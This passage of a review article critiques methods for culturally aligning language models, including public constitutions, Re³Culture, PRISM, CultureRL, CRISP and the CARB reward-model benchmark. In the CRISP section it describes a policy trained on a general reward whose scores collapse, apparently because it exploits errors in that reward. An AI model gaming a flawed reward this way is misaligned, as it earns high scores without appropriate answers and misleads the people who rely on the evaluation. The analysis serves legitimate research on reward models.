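Here $G$ is the set of opinion groups and $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated probability that a random member of group $g$ agrees with the statement. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff score at 0.723.

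Multiplying the probabilities penalizes any statement that one group dislikes. If the opinion groups were the two age groups in the example about parents, the norm would score 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24. With 55% support in both groups, it would score only 0.30. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each to pass.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose would govern. The formula answers part of this objection, since a group with one-third of the participants could block a statement, but it doesn't protect a minority too small to form its own group. The outcome also depends on how many groups the software finds. Support of 90% in every group gives a score of 0.81 with two groups, but 0.59 with five. When a group blocks a statement, the constitution has nothing on that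 subject. This is a serious limitation for cultural alignment, because the questions that divide a society are often the ones that need guidance.

Huang and colleagues reworded the remaining statements as instructions for a judge and trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution scored 72.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 72.4% for the other, and 85.6% against 85.2% on school mathematics. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test.

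However, its answers to opinion polls were two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to take a side. A model trained on a public's wishes for AI behaviour does not necessarily share that public's opinions. The team did not measure how well the model followed each principle, a question that *C3AI* (2025) still described as open a year later. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

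### Asking members of a community

For their dataset, Re³Culture, Yao and colleagues collected both principles and answers to concrete questions from members of Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean cultures. Participants had to show a sustained connection to their culture, and the researchers looked for consistent evidence of this in nationality, ethnicity, length of residence, main language, family background and the culture each person identified with. Participants also needed at least some familiarity with language models.

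The researchers gave priority to qualified participants from groups that the sample still lacked. They tracked age and gender everywhere, as well as region in China (divided into five), metropolitan or other residence in Japan and South Korea, and ethnicity in Singapore. Local annotation companies recruited the participants because the research platform Prolific had only dozens of people available in China and Singapore. The researchers aimed to cover differences within each community and don't claim to have reproduced national populations exactly.

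The paper reports more than 700 participants, and its detailed tables list 924: 210 in China, 186 each in Japan and South Korea, and 342 in Singapore. Fewer people contributed the principles and the answers to concrete questions. The averages per person imply about 504, including only 97 in South Korea.

Participants filled in questionnaires based on Schwartz's and Hofstede's theories. They then chose topics, such as obligations to parents, and wrote three to five principles on each, ranked by importance. The instructions supplied sentence openings such as "people are encouraged to" and "people should avoid". This produced 21,631 principles. For the concrete questions, participants ranked the values that mattered, wrote an answer and listed responses that would be inappropriate. This produced 6,402 records on 4,219 distinct questions.

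Participants answered each concrete question from two perspectives, their community's and their own. Asked whether a person should stay in the background and not seek the spotlight, a participant in Singapore ranked modesty first for the community but rewarding achievement first for themselves. The instructions for the 21,631 principles asked how people in the culture are generally expected to think or act, so a reward model that used these principles would enforce perceived expectations, including some that members privately reject. Yao and colleagues warn that such perceptions can repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people actually value.

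Language models also influenced the dataset. GPT-5.2 filtered the candidate questions, and one filter kept only questions that models answered differently when role-playing different cultures. For each question, participants chose from up to 12 values derived from model answers and could add their own. They answered only questions they had rated at least 4 out of 5 for cultural importance, distinctiveness and plausibility. Re³Culture is therefore useful for studying cases where people see their culture as different, but it cannot show how often cultures differ over ordinary requests.

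### Narrow samples and simulated people

To test how much the choice of participants matters, Yao and colleagues compared groups on Schwartz's ten values. They subtracted each person's average score from that person's scores, which leaves only relative priorities, and measured the distance between groups $G$ and $H$ as

$$D(G,H) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \left|\mu_{G,j} - \mu_{H,j}\right|$$

where $\mu_{G,j}$ is group $G$'s average score on value $j$. The original answers ran from 0 to 5. The distance was 0.306 between demographic groups within a country and 0.354 between countries, so the differences inside a country were about 86% as large as those between countries.

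The first figure in this comparison is probably inflated, because averages from small groups are noisy. The second would probably be higher with a wider selection of countries, since all four are Asian and three share a Confucian heritage. Still, random subsets of a country's participants were closer to its full sample, on average, than single demographic groups or other countries were. A developer with a small budget would probably do better to recruit a mixed group than a larger group of, say, young city residents.

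Simulated participants were a poor substitute for real ones. Yao and colleagues tested leading general models, models developed in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and versions of Qwen3.5-27B they had trained on cultural data. Asking a model to play a member of the culture brought its questionnaire answers closer to people's, but the answers of random human subsets were closer still. The model's answers also varied less across assigned demographic profiles than people's did across real groups. The simulations tended to match adults aged 18 to 44 better than older ones. In Singapore, they matched Chinese, Indian and Malay participants better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

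In nearly every country, the simulations also matched participants' perceptions of their community's beliefs more closely than their own beliefs. Norms generated this way would mostly describe what people think others in their culture believe. Role-playing did not consistently improve the match on open-ended questions, so good questionnaire results are weak evidence that a model can write norms for real situations.

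### From a general value to a particular case

Even a perfectly representative survey of people's general values does not reliably predict their particular decisions. Yao and colleagues tested whether a participant's answers to the Schwartz questionnaire predicted which of two values that person would rank higher in a concrete question. These predictions were correct about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

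Measurement error explains some of this. The questionnaire has only 21 items for ten values, and GPT-5.4 assigned each value that participants selected to one of the ten. Errors in the questionnaire scores or in these assignments would push the result towards 50%. But participants' priorities also changed a lot between topics. In questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity made up 20.1% of the weight that participants gave to the ten values, and self-direction 15.3%. In questions about personal life choices, conformity fell to 11.5% and self-direction rose to 36.1%.

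A principle such as "conformity matters more than self-direction" would therefore be right for one topic and badly wrong for the other. For a model to advise the user with the sick father, its developers need principles about care and careers, preferably from people who have had to weigh one against the other.

Choosing topics also requires local knowledge. Participants in Singapore chose questions about religion 2.07 percentage points more often than the four-country average, and those in China chose questions about family 1.27 points more often. These differences are small, but the countries differed more in the specific situations participants chose within a broad topic.

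### Learning from people's comparisons

People can often recognize a good answer even when they cannot state the rule behind it. This is the main argument for learning from comparisons instead of principles. A comparison also records how someone weighs several considerations in a particular situation, so nobody has to write down the weights. Developers can collect such judgments within a community, as with the multilingual ratings in the CARE dataset.

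*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) combines stated values and ratings of AI answers from the same 1,500 people, who were born in 75 countries. The sample included groups matched to the UK and US censuses, and smaller groups from elsewhere. In late 2023, participants described their values, wrote instructions for an ideal AI, and rated how important various qualities of an answer were. Researchers then asked them to hold six conversations with AI models: two on any subject, two about their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

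PRISM contains 8,011 conversations, each linked to a profile of the person who gave the ratings. All participants used English, and the sample leaned white, Western and educated. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so PRISM provides little evidence about how people judge long, careful advice.

Participants' stated preferences were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. This suggests that general statements leave out much of what guides people in practice, which supports using comparisons. Kirk and colleagues caution that the conversations, the models or the task design might also explain the weak link.

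The choice of raters affected the results here too. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, while Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. In one simulation, Kirk and colleagues let 100 white Americans choose a model for everyone. Their choice seemed to suit the US population as a whole slightly better than one made by 100 representative people, but it left non-white participants worse off. Even the best model for Americans had only a 45% chance of giving a participant's favourite among the answers shown, so any single model would disappoint many people.

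They also leave the reasons for a preference unclear. Yao and colleagues took PRISM conversations about values and controversies from 200 users and had GPT-5.4 classify the written feedback from 775 of these conversations. The feedback mentioned helpfulness in 55.7% of cases, factuality in 29.5%, fluency in 17.4% and agreement with the user's values in only 11.4%. The share mentioning values did not rise steadily as the difference in values between the chosen and rejected answers grew. It was 5.7% in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences, then 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4% in the quarters with successively larger differences.

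The 11.4% probably understates the influence of values. PRISM's feedback question covered what was good, bad or missing in the conversation as a whole, not why the participant preferred one answer. Someone may also call advice "helpful" because it rests on assumptions they share. PRISM's separate ratings of the reasons for each choice would have been a more direct test. Kirk and colleagues found that features such as length, formatting and refusals explained only 6% of the variation in scores, so these don't account for most preferences either. But a reward model trained on the choices alone can't separate agreement about values from everything else that people liked.

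Even people who reach the same conclusion can hold different values. Two participants in Re³Culture, one from Singapore and one from China, both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared mainly about accuracy, and the second about public safety and social order. Someone who saw only their shared conclusion couldn't tell that they might well disagree about an accurate report that caused panic.

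Ranked values help to separate such cases, but only to a limited extent. A language-model judge rated 95.3% of participants' answers as consistent with their ranked values. After the researchers swapped the top two values, it still rated 84.5% as consistent. Only 34.9% of the answers clearly reflected the original order. Many answers would therefore earn credit under either ranking, so a reward based on them would do little to teach the policy which value came first.

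People can at least read and dispute written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, criticize developers for letting crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they see fit, and warn that the resulting training may work in Western contexts but fall short elsewhere. A written principle has the same weakness if its key terms are vague.

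Members of a community could write the principles and then supply sample comparisons to determine each principle's weight, as Pan and colleagues suggest for rubrics.

### Is a country too coarse a unit?

The small gap between 0.306 and 0.354 is an argument against country-level norms. If a country's age groups, regions and ethnic groups differ almost as much as whole countries do, a single Chinese or Singaporean norm will misdescribe many people. In PRISM, too, people who asked nearly identical questions preferred different answers. One cluster of such questions, about whether God exists, included seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

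Yao and colleagues reply that a single global standard hides even more variation, and that full personalization needs a lot of information about each user, which developers don't have for new users. Individual preferences also leave out part of the situation. For example, whether a move abroad will hurt the user's parents depends on what the parents and their relatives expect, and community norms are evidence of those expectations.

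Smaller groups would help in some cases, as with ethnicity in Singapore, but they would soon contain too few participants. Dividing the 210 people in China by five regions, two genders and four age bands would leave about five in each group. Norms based on five people could easily be less accurate than the national norms.

These replies justify using a country as a first guess. Yao and colleagues write that information about a community should be open to revision and should not override the values a user expresses. A reward that always favours the national norm would override those values when the two conflict. To avoid this, developers would need to include prompts in which users reject the norm, and reward answers that respect their choice.

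## What happens when models are trained on cultural norms?

Two recent projects have used written norms to train a policy. CultureRL uses majority answers to the World Values Survey as its norms, and a language model checks the policy's answers against them. CRISP starts from existing collections of norms and trains a scalar reward model. Both report more culturally appropriate answers than their baselines, but their evaluations need as much scrutiny as their training methods.

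### Survey answers as a reward

In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) first selected WVS questions whose most common answer differed between countries. They then used GPT-4o to pick out the 62 closely tied to themes such as gender roles and family obligations. They shortened each question to a concept, such as "Work prioritization over leisure", and sorted the concepts by meaning into eight clusters. They combined each concept with a country's most common answer to make a norm statement. One Turkish norm is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time. Like other norms taken from survey majorities, it doesn't show how large the majority was.

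Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, as the policy. They trained it for Argentina, Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Germany, Iraq, South Korea, Turkey and the United States, both separately and together. Each country had 500 training questions, taken from data generated from WVS items with CultureLLM's method. A program dropped any question too far in meaning from all eight clusters (a cosine distance above 0.6), since no norm would help to judge the answers. For each remaining question, it looked up the country's norms in the nearest cluster.

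GPT-4o-mini then compared the policy's answers with those norms. An answer scored +1 if it supported at least one norm and contradicted none, −1 if it contradicted any, and 0 if it was unrelated or evasive. GRPO used these rewards to update the policy.

### Why a neutral answer loses

Suppose the Turkish policy is given the question "Is work the main part of life?" and generates four answers. The answers are invented, but the rewards follow CultureRL's rule.

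| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, work comes first and free time has to fit around it | +1 | +0.90 |
| Yes, put your work before leisure, because your family relies on it | +1 | +0.90 |
| It depends on the person | 0 | −0.30 |
| No, free time matters more than work | −1 | −1.51 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83. The answer that takes no side gets a reward of 0, which is below the group's average, so training makes it less likely.

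The neutral answer's advantage depends on the other answers in the group. If the other three had all contradicted the norm, the neutral answer would have had an advantage of +1.73, and training would have encouraged it. A policy that starts out opposed to a norm may therefore learn to answer neutrally before it learns to agree. Once all four answers support the norm, their rewards are equal and the question provides no further training signal.

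The rule can also penalize answers that give both sides. A user might learn more from "most people in Turkey put work first, but plenty don't", yet a strict judge could read the second half as a contradiction and give −1. Zhao and colleagues report that CultureRL's answers are typically shorter and more decisive than those of a model trained by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates written answers. On the work question, the fine-tuned Turkish model wrote that views vary and recommended a balanced perspective, while CultureRL's model wrote that work is typically a significant part of life in Turkey. The Iraqi models' answers about family care differ in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues consider this decisiveness a success. The reward rule probably accounts for much of it, although no experiment isolates its effect.

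### CultureRL against fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues used three tests. The first column of results below compares the model's distribution of answers to WVS questions with each country's, where 100 is a perfect match. The second uses Hofstede's questionnaire to measure the model's distance from published national scores on his dimensions. The third gives F1 scores for detecting offensive language, hate speech and bias in the nine countries' languages. F1 falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. All figures are averages over the nine countries, calculated from the published results.

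| Training | WVS match (higher is better) | Hofstede distance (lower is better) | Moderation F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 245.9 | 41.2 |
| Fine-tuning, one country per model | 75.9 | 163.5 | 42.7 |
| CultureRL, one country per model | 79.5 | 120.0 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuning, all nine countries | 79.5 | 135.0 | 42.1 |
| CultureRL, all nine countries | 82.8 | 117.7 | 48.2 |

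CultureRL beats fine-tuning by 3 to 4 points on the WVS match. Pooling the nine countries' data improves fine-tuning by about the same amount, so the choice of algorithm matters no more here than the amount and variety of data. The comparison is also a little unfair to fine-tuning, which imitated one written answer per question, while GPT-4o-mini judged every answer that CultureRL's policy sampled during training.

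The exceptions were Brazil in the separate models and South Korea in the pooled one, where fine-tuning gave the better WVS match. The match for Iraq improved most over the untrained model, from 70.8 to 86.4 with separate training.

CultureRL also outperforms prompting. Adding similar WVS statements to the prompt raised the average WVS match only to 75.1. It also increased the Hofstede distance and cut the moderation score to 31.6, perhaps because a 3-billion-parameter model handles extra material poorly. A larger model might benefit much more from the same prompt.

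Zhao and colleagues also varied which norms they gave the judge. When they replaced the clusters with all of a country's norms at once, Iraq's WVS match fell from 86.4 to 82.8, still 12 points above the untrained model's 70.8. When they gave the judge only the five norms closest in meaning to each question, the match fell to 72.3, barely above the untrained model. The same change lowered Turkey's match by only about 2 points and the United States' by 1.

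To check the judge, GPT-4o-mini, the researchers had the untrained Qwen model answer 101 training questions and labelled the answers against the Chinese norms by hand. GPT-4o-mini agreed with 81.2% of the labels. A single error can matter. In the Turkish example, if the judge mistook "it depends on the person" for support, that answer's advantage would go from −0.30 to +0.58, so training would encourage the answer instead of discouraging it. Random errors would mostly average out over many questions, but a consistent misreading of one norm would not. The check also covers only one country and answers from before training, so it provides little evidence of how well GPT-4o-mini judged the answers the policy wrote later, after training on 500 questions to raise its scores.

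### Training and testing on the same survey

CultureRL's norms, training questions and main test all come from the World Values Survey (WVS). The main text does not describe any separation between the questions used to derive the norms and those used for scoring. A better WVS match therefore shows only that the policy learned what it was rewarded for, not the "high-level cultural principles" that the researchers claim it learned. A more convincing experiment would train on seven of the eight clusters and test on the eighth.

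The match is also an odd measure of success here, because the reward teaches the model to give the majority's answer. Suppose a country splits 55 to 45 on a question with two options. On the measure that Zhao and colleagues use (one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with base-2 logarithms), a model that always gave the majority's answer would score about 73, and one that tossed a coin would score 99.8. If the split were 95 to 5, always giving the majority's answer would score about 97. A model that maximized the reward would therefore lose points wherever opinion was divided. The scores still rose, which suggests that the model was often even further from the country's split before training, or that training did not make it always choose the majority's answer.

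The researchers also compared CultureRL with the fine-tuned model on open-ended answers. GPT-4o selected value-related questions from PRISM, and the researchers sampled 100 of them. GPT-4o was then given each country's full list of WVS norms and judged which model's answer suited the culture better. It preferred CultureRL's more often for most countries. The questions were new, but the norms were the same ones used in training, and the judge was closely related to the model that gave the rewards. The result is decent evidence that the training carries over to free conversation, although nobody from the nine countries assessed whether the answers were appropriate.

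The other two tests are more independent, since Hofstede's questionnaire is a different survey and the moderation data don't come from a survey. For Chinese, the moderation score rose from 34.8 to 61.9 in the pooled model, and overlap with the WVS can hardly explain that gain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made better use of knowledge from pretraining. But in Bangladesh, Germany and the United States, the pooled fine-tuned model did slightly better at moderation, and spotting hate speech is a very different task from advising someone about work or parents.

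### How far can survey-style tests be trusted?

Even without the circularity, a survey score is an unreliable description of a model. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number, the models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between the 15 countries in the data (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

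They also asked the models to answer as a typical person from each country. The distance between the models' answers and people's was 6.14 times the distance between people in different countries, or 1.94 times with an automatically optimized prompt. Survey answers from another country would have been closer to people's real answers than the model's imitation was. This is consistent with the earlier finding that naming a nationality brings GPT models closer to most countries' answers, since a model can move closer and still be far away.

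An earlier study reported that GPT-4o valued people's lives differently depending on their nationality. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they used a four-point scale that forced a choice, but when they added a fifth option, "no preference", GPT-4o picked it in every comparison. Leaving out a neutral option can therefore create the preference that a test measures. CultureRL's reward similarly pushes the policy away from neutrality.

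Khan and colleagues stop short of calling such tests worthless. They ran a limited set of experiments themselves, and they accept that models may have stable cultural preferences in narrow circumstances. Later studies have mostly sharpened the criticism. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* defines a noise-to-signal ratio for each model $m$ and question $q$:

$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

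The ratio's numerator is the standard deviation of a model's answers across repeated runs plus their standard deviation across rewordings of the prompt. Its denominator is the standard deviation between models. If the ratio exceeds 1, the noise is larger than the differences between models that researchers want to interpret. This happened for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question, and for GPT-4o on six of ten questions.

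In the same experiments, changing the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the cultural map, comparable to the distance between countries. Qwen2.5-3B, which is the size of model that CultureRL trains, moved by only 0.11. This is mildly encouraging for CultureRL, but it covers only one source of noise, and the model tested had not had the cultural training.

How alignment is measured can also change the result. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave 143 WVS items to four open models and measured the mean squared difference from people's average answers. For one version of Mistral, the difference from Americans was 0.188 when the model always chose its most likely next word, and 0.022 when it sampled. For comparison, Germany and Iran differ by 0.069. The sampled answers were close to Americans' on average, but they were not related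 to each other in the same way. People who give one answer tend to give certain others, and this pattern differed more between Mistral and Americans (1.62 on Libovický's measure) than between any two human populations he compared (0.64 to 0.95). The same objection applies to CultureRL's WVS match, because comparing answer distributions one question at a time cannot show whether answers to different questions go together as people's do.

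Some of this matters less for a comparison before and after training. If the wording of a question biases both models equally, the bias cancels out, so the 15-point gain for Iraq is hard to dismiss as noise. The 3-point advantage over fine-tuning is easier to doubt, because the results table gives single figures without error bars. Zhao and colleagues would need to reword the questions and repeat the training to show that the advantage persists.

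A model's survey answers may also be a poor guide to the advice it gives. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites a comparison of three ways of probing a model's values, in which the values found were only weakly related to how the model behaved in situations where values mattered. Similarly, in CultureRL's own examples, both trained models picked the majority's option on the related survey questions, but the fine-tuned one went back to general remarks when it answered freely.

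### CRISP: norms that the scenario leaves unstated

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,636 norms from three existing benchmarks on everyday customs, food and etiquette, rather than on survey questions. For each norm, GPT-5.5 generated up to three settings with different times, places and relationships. Another prompt turned each setting into a scenario with a practical question, which had to make the norm relevant without stating it. For the norm of opening a gift on receiving it, one scenario has a German office give a departing colleague a present, and the colleague has to decide whether to open it immediately.

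GPT-5.5 then tried to answer each question without seeing the norm. A second copy, which could see it, checked whether the answer was appropriate, whether the first copy had worked out the norm from clues in the scenario, and whether the scenario gave the norm away. If any check failed, further copies rewrote the scenario or advised on a new answer, for up to five rounds. This produced 4,430 questions about 19 cultures. Because the process kept adding clues until GPT-5.5 could recognize the norm, the norms are probably easier to recognize in these questions than in real situations.

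Yuan and colleagues set aside 222 questions as a test called NormCompass. GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent OpenAI model, scores each answer against the norm, from 1 for a clearly wrong action to 5 for a fully appropriate one.

For the training questions, the researchers gathered answers from ten models and added others deliberately written to be better or worse. GPT-5.6 Sol scored these in the same way. The researchers then paired answers with different scores, using at most eight pairs per question, and trained two scalar reward models on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry method. The larger model, CRISP-RM-4B, has 4 billion parameters. Its input includes the culture, scenario, question and answer, but not the norm, so changing a norm requires retraining the model, as with Constitutional AI.

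The researchers first tested best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of several answers, using answers from six small models. Random answers averaged 3.60 on NormCompass. When CRISP-RM-4B picked the best of 16, the average was 3.92, compared with 3.83 for picks by the strongest general reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. Even the picks of the 0.6-billion-parameter CRISP model averaged 3.87.

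The evaluation also used *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark whose scenarios each involve three norms from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs. Scores run from −100 to 100. On the questions for CRISP's cultures, randomly selected answers averaged 56.9, and the answers CRISP-RM-4B chose from 16 candidates averaged 60.2. All seven general reward models scored below random selection when choosing from 8 candidates, and lower still when choosing from 16.

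### Training with CRISP, and a collapse

Yuan and colleagues then trained three policies with GRPO. The general reward in the table is Skywork-Reward-V2, which is the same size as CRISP-RM-4B. CulShield consists of yes/no questions about cultural knowledge.

| Policy | Reward | NormCompass | CultureForest | CulShield (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 3.27 | 56.2 | 73.1 |
| | General | 3.52 | 24.0 | 76.7 |
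| | CRISP | 3.69 | 57.6 | 80.2 |
| | CRISP + norm grounding | 3.86 | 60.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 3.71 | 60.1 | 69.6 |
| | General | 3.60 | 29.4 | 72.4 |
| | CRISP | 3.95 | 60.1 | 74.1 |
| | CRISP + norm grounding | 4.01 | 58.8 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 2.29 | 39.9 | 55.8 |
| | General | 2.77 | 31.9 | 61.8 |
| | CRISP | 3.02 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| | CRISP + norm grounding | 3.09 | 53.7 | 57.2 |

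CRISP raised NormCompass scores for every policy. On CultureForest, one Qwen model gained 1.4 points, the other gained nothing, and the DeepSeek model gained almost 12. Before training, many of the DeepSeek model's answers were not in the required format and scored zero, so part of its gain came from learning the format. Among correctly formatted answers, its gain falls from almost 12 points to 9.2 on CultureForest and from 0.73 to 0.42 on NormCompass.

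Training with the general reward improved Qwen3-4B's scores on NormCompass and CulShield, but its CultureForest score fell from 56 to 24. Yuan and colleagues do not explain the drop. Formatting does not account for it, since the drop is just as large among valid answers. The score fell progressively during training, as one would expect if the policy were exploiting errors in the reward.

CultureForest's scoring offers a clue. A small classifier decides whether an answer satisfies, ignores or violates each of the three norms. Satisfying a norm counts as +1, violating it as −1, and a neutral answer as −0.5, with half weight for norms that people may sometimes break. If the verdicts are distributed alike for strict and lenient norms, the score works out as

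$$100\,(s - 0.5\,n - v)$$

where $s$, $n$ and $v$ are the shares of satisfied, neutral and violated verdicts. With no violations at all, a fall from 56 to 24 would mean that the policy went from satisfying about 71% of norms to about 49%, or from 2.1 norms per question to 1.5. The same fall would also result if 16% of all verdicts switched from satisfied to violated.

*CultureForest* reports violation rates generally below 1% in the models it tested, and neutral rates between about 25% and 56%. A drift towards non-committal answers is therefore the likelier explanation, but those models had not been trained on a flawed reward. Another result from Yuan and colleagues fits badly with this explanation. They wrote 71 sets of three equally fluent and polite answers: one appropriate, one generic and one that recommended the opposite action. General reward models could often tell the appropriate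 answer from the generic one, but were much less reliable at telling it from the opposite one. In the German example, they preferred the opposite answer, which was to give warm thanks and open the present later in private. A policy trained on such preferences might well learn to give definite but wrong answers. CARB, a benchmark for the cultural awareness of reward models, tests weaknesses of this sort more widely.

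The policy might also have learned to concentrate on one decisive action. That would help on NormCompass, where each question has one norm, but would leave other norms unaddressed on CultureForest. However, the CRISP policies trained on the same single-norm questions and did not collapse. A breakdown of the classifier's verdicts for the collapsed policies would resolve most of this uncertainty.

A reward that did use written norms failed in a similar way. Yuan and colleagues built their own version of CuSiR, which combines scores for cultural fit, social fit and politeness. Llama-3-8B gave all three scores and was given the norm when judging cultural fit. Training on this reward cut Qwen3-4B's CultureForest score to 24.5 and lowered the scores of all three policies on all three tests. This version may perform worse than the original CuSiR, but the result is a reason not to assume that a small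 judge will produce a usable reward just because it is given the right principle.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

CRISP-RM sees only the final answer, so a policy could earn a high reward by luck or by copying a style. Yuan and colleagues therefore added norm-grounding supervision. A classifier based on Qwen3-8B reads the norm, the answer and the policy's stated reasons, and estimates the probability $p$ that the response is grounded in the norm. The total reward is

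$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{CRISP}} + \lambda p$$

where $r_{\text{CRISP}}$ is the cultural reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, an answer with a cultural reward of 0.70 would end up with 0.88 if $p$ were 0.9, and with 0.72 if $p$ were 0.1. So the classifier mainly decides between answers that CRISP-RM likes about equally. Values of 0.1 and 0.2 for $\lambda$ worked about as well as any in most settings.

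Adding norm grounding raised NormCompass scores for all three policies, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's CultureForest score from 60.1 to 58.8. The drop was a formatting problem, since the score among valid answers rose slightly, from 60.9 to 61.2. Invalid answers score zero, so about 4% of answers must have been invalid with norm grounding and about 1% without. Nothing suggests that the policy's cultural judgment got worse, although a user who needed an answer in a fixed format would still have been worse off. On CulShield, norm grounding also reduced CRISP's gain by 2 to 3 points for the other two policies.

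Training did not help every kind of answer. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each untrained policy's reasons recognized the norm. Where they had missed it, CRISP raised the average quality of the answers from 2.29 to 3.17. Where they had recognized it clearly, quality fell from 4.77 to 4.44, or to 4.63 with norm grounding. Yuan and colleagues treat this drop as damage that norm grounding partly repairs, but some of it is probably chance. Each policy answered each question only once, and answers selected for being good tend to be followed by worse ones even if the policy hasn't changed. For the same reason, some of the improvement among the poor answers would have happened without training. Sampling the untrained policy a second time would show how large this effect is.

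### Who marks the answers?

GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers used to train CRISP-RM, and it also scores NormCompass. Any quirk in how it judges appropriate behaviour would pass through the reward model into the policy and raise the policy's NormCompass score. The researchers compared GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with those of two people on 100 answers. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the model's agreement with the people was 0.73, and the people's agreement with each other was 0.70. That is reassuring about how the model applies a norm, but the annotators were given the written norm and weren't asked whether people in that culture would recognize it.

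CultureForest is the better evidence, because its norms and classifier are separate from CRISP's training, and the classifier was trained partly on human labels. On that test, CRISP with norm grounding raised Qwen3-4B's score by 4 points and the DeepSeek model's by 14, but lowered Qwen3-8B's by about 1. The test is not fully independent, because CRISP, CultureForest and CultureRL all come from Harbin Institute of Technology, and the first two share authors. A replication by another group would therefore be very valuable.

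Neither *CRISP* nor the main text of *CultureRL* reports a test of mathematics, coding or general instruction-following, so we can't tell whether the policies became worse at other tasks. The closest measures are content moderation, yes/no questions about customs and the share of correctly formatted answers, which are weak substitutes. Earlier work cited by Libovický gives some reason to test further, since training on WVS data undermined factual knowledge and made different cultures' answers more alike.

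## Do reward models judge culture or only its surface?

A policy can learn only what its reward model scores, so if the score depends on whether an answer names the right country or uses the right language, training will improve those features and may leave the advice unchanged. CRISP's German example showed that general reward models can prefer a warm, polite answer that breaks the local norm. Two benchmarks from 2025 test for such weaknesses on a larger scale. CARB measures whether reward models can pick the culturally right answer, and EVALUESTEER measures whether they can follow a user's values when style favours a different answer.

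### One right answer in four

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Cultural Awareness Reward Modeling Benchmark (CARB), built from 8,576 prompts. It covers ten cultures, each labelled by its language, so American and British questions both count as English, and Saudi, Iraqi and Jordanian ones as Arabic. The benchmark has 2,080 questions about everyday customs, 2,496 about values, 2,000 about offensive language and 2,000 about idioms and proverbs. For each question, the reward model must pick the one right answer from four, so guessing would score 25%.

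Qwen3-235B, a large open model prompted to act as a judge, had the highest average, 76.5%. GPT-4.1 came next with 75.9%, and the best scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, reached 73.0%. Generative models took seven of the top ten places. No model scored above 70.4% in Arabic, whereas GPT-4.1 reached 85.3% in German. The reward models did best on offensive language, with most scores around 80%, and worst on values, where their scores also varied most between cultures. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

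Scalar models did better in English, where one scored 77.5% against Qwen3-235B's 71.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to questions with very similar answers, which they say scalar models distinguish better. In one question, the user wants to decline a colleague's invitation politely. The right answer ends with "I'd love to join another time", and a wrong one with "maybe I can join next time". But either reply would surely be acceptable in an English-speaking office, so choosing between them is a poor test of cultural awareness.

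### Where the right and wrong answers came from

For customs and values, strong language models wrote the right answers using reference material about the relevant culture. A program made them try again if an answer's meaning was too far from the reference. A pool of 24 models of varying ability wrote the wrong answers using material about a different culture, such as American material for a question about China. The program then discarded any wrong answer that resembled the correct reference.

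This procedure could help some judges more than others. Qwen3-235B, which ranks first, wrote some of the answers, and language models may favour their own writing. The same bias could hurt Qwen2.5-72B, which ranks sixth and wrote some of the wrong answers. A bigger problem is probably that stronger models wrote the right answers, so a judge could beat chance by picking the best-written one. The instructions for generative judges also named the culture to consider and asked them to look for cultural awareness, while scalar models only scored each answer.

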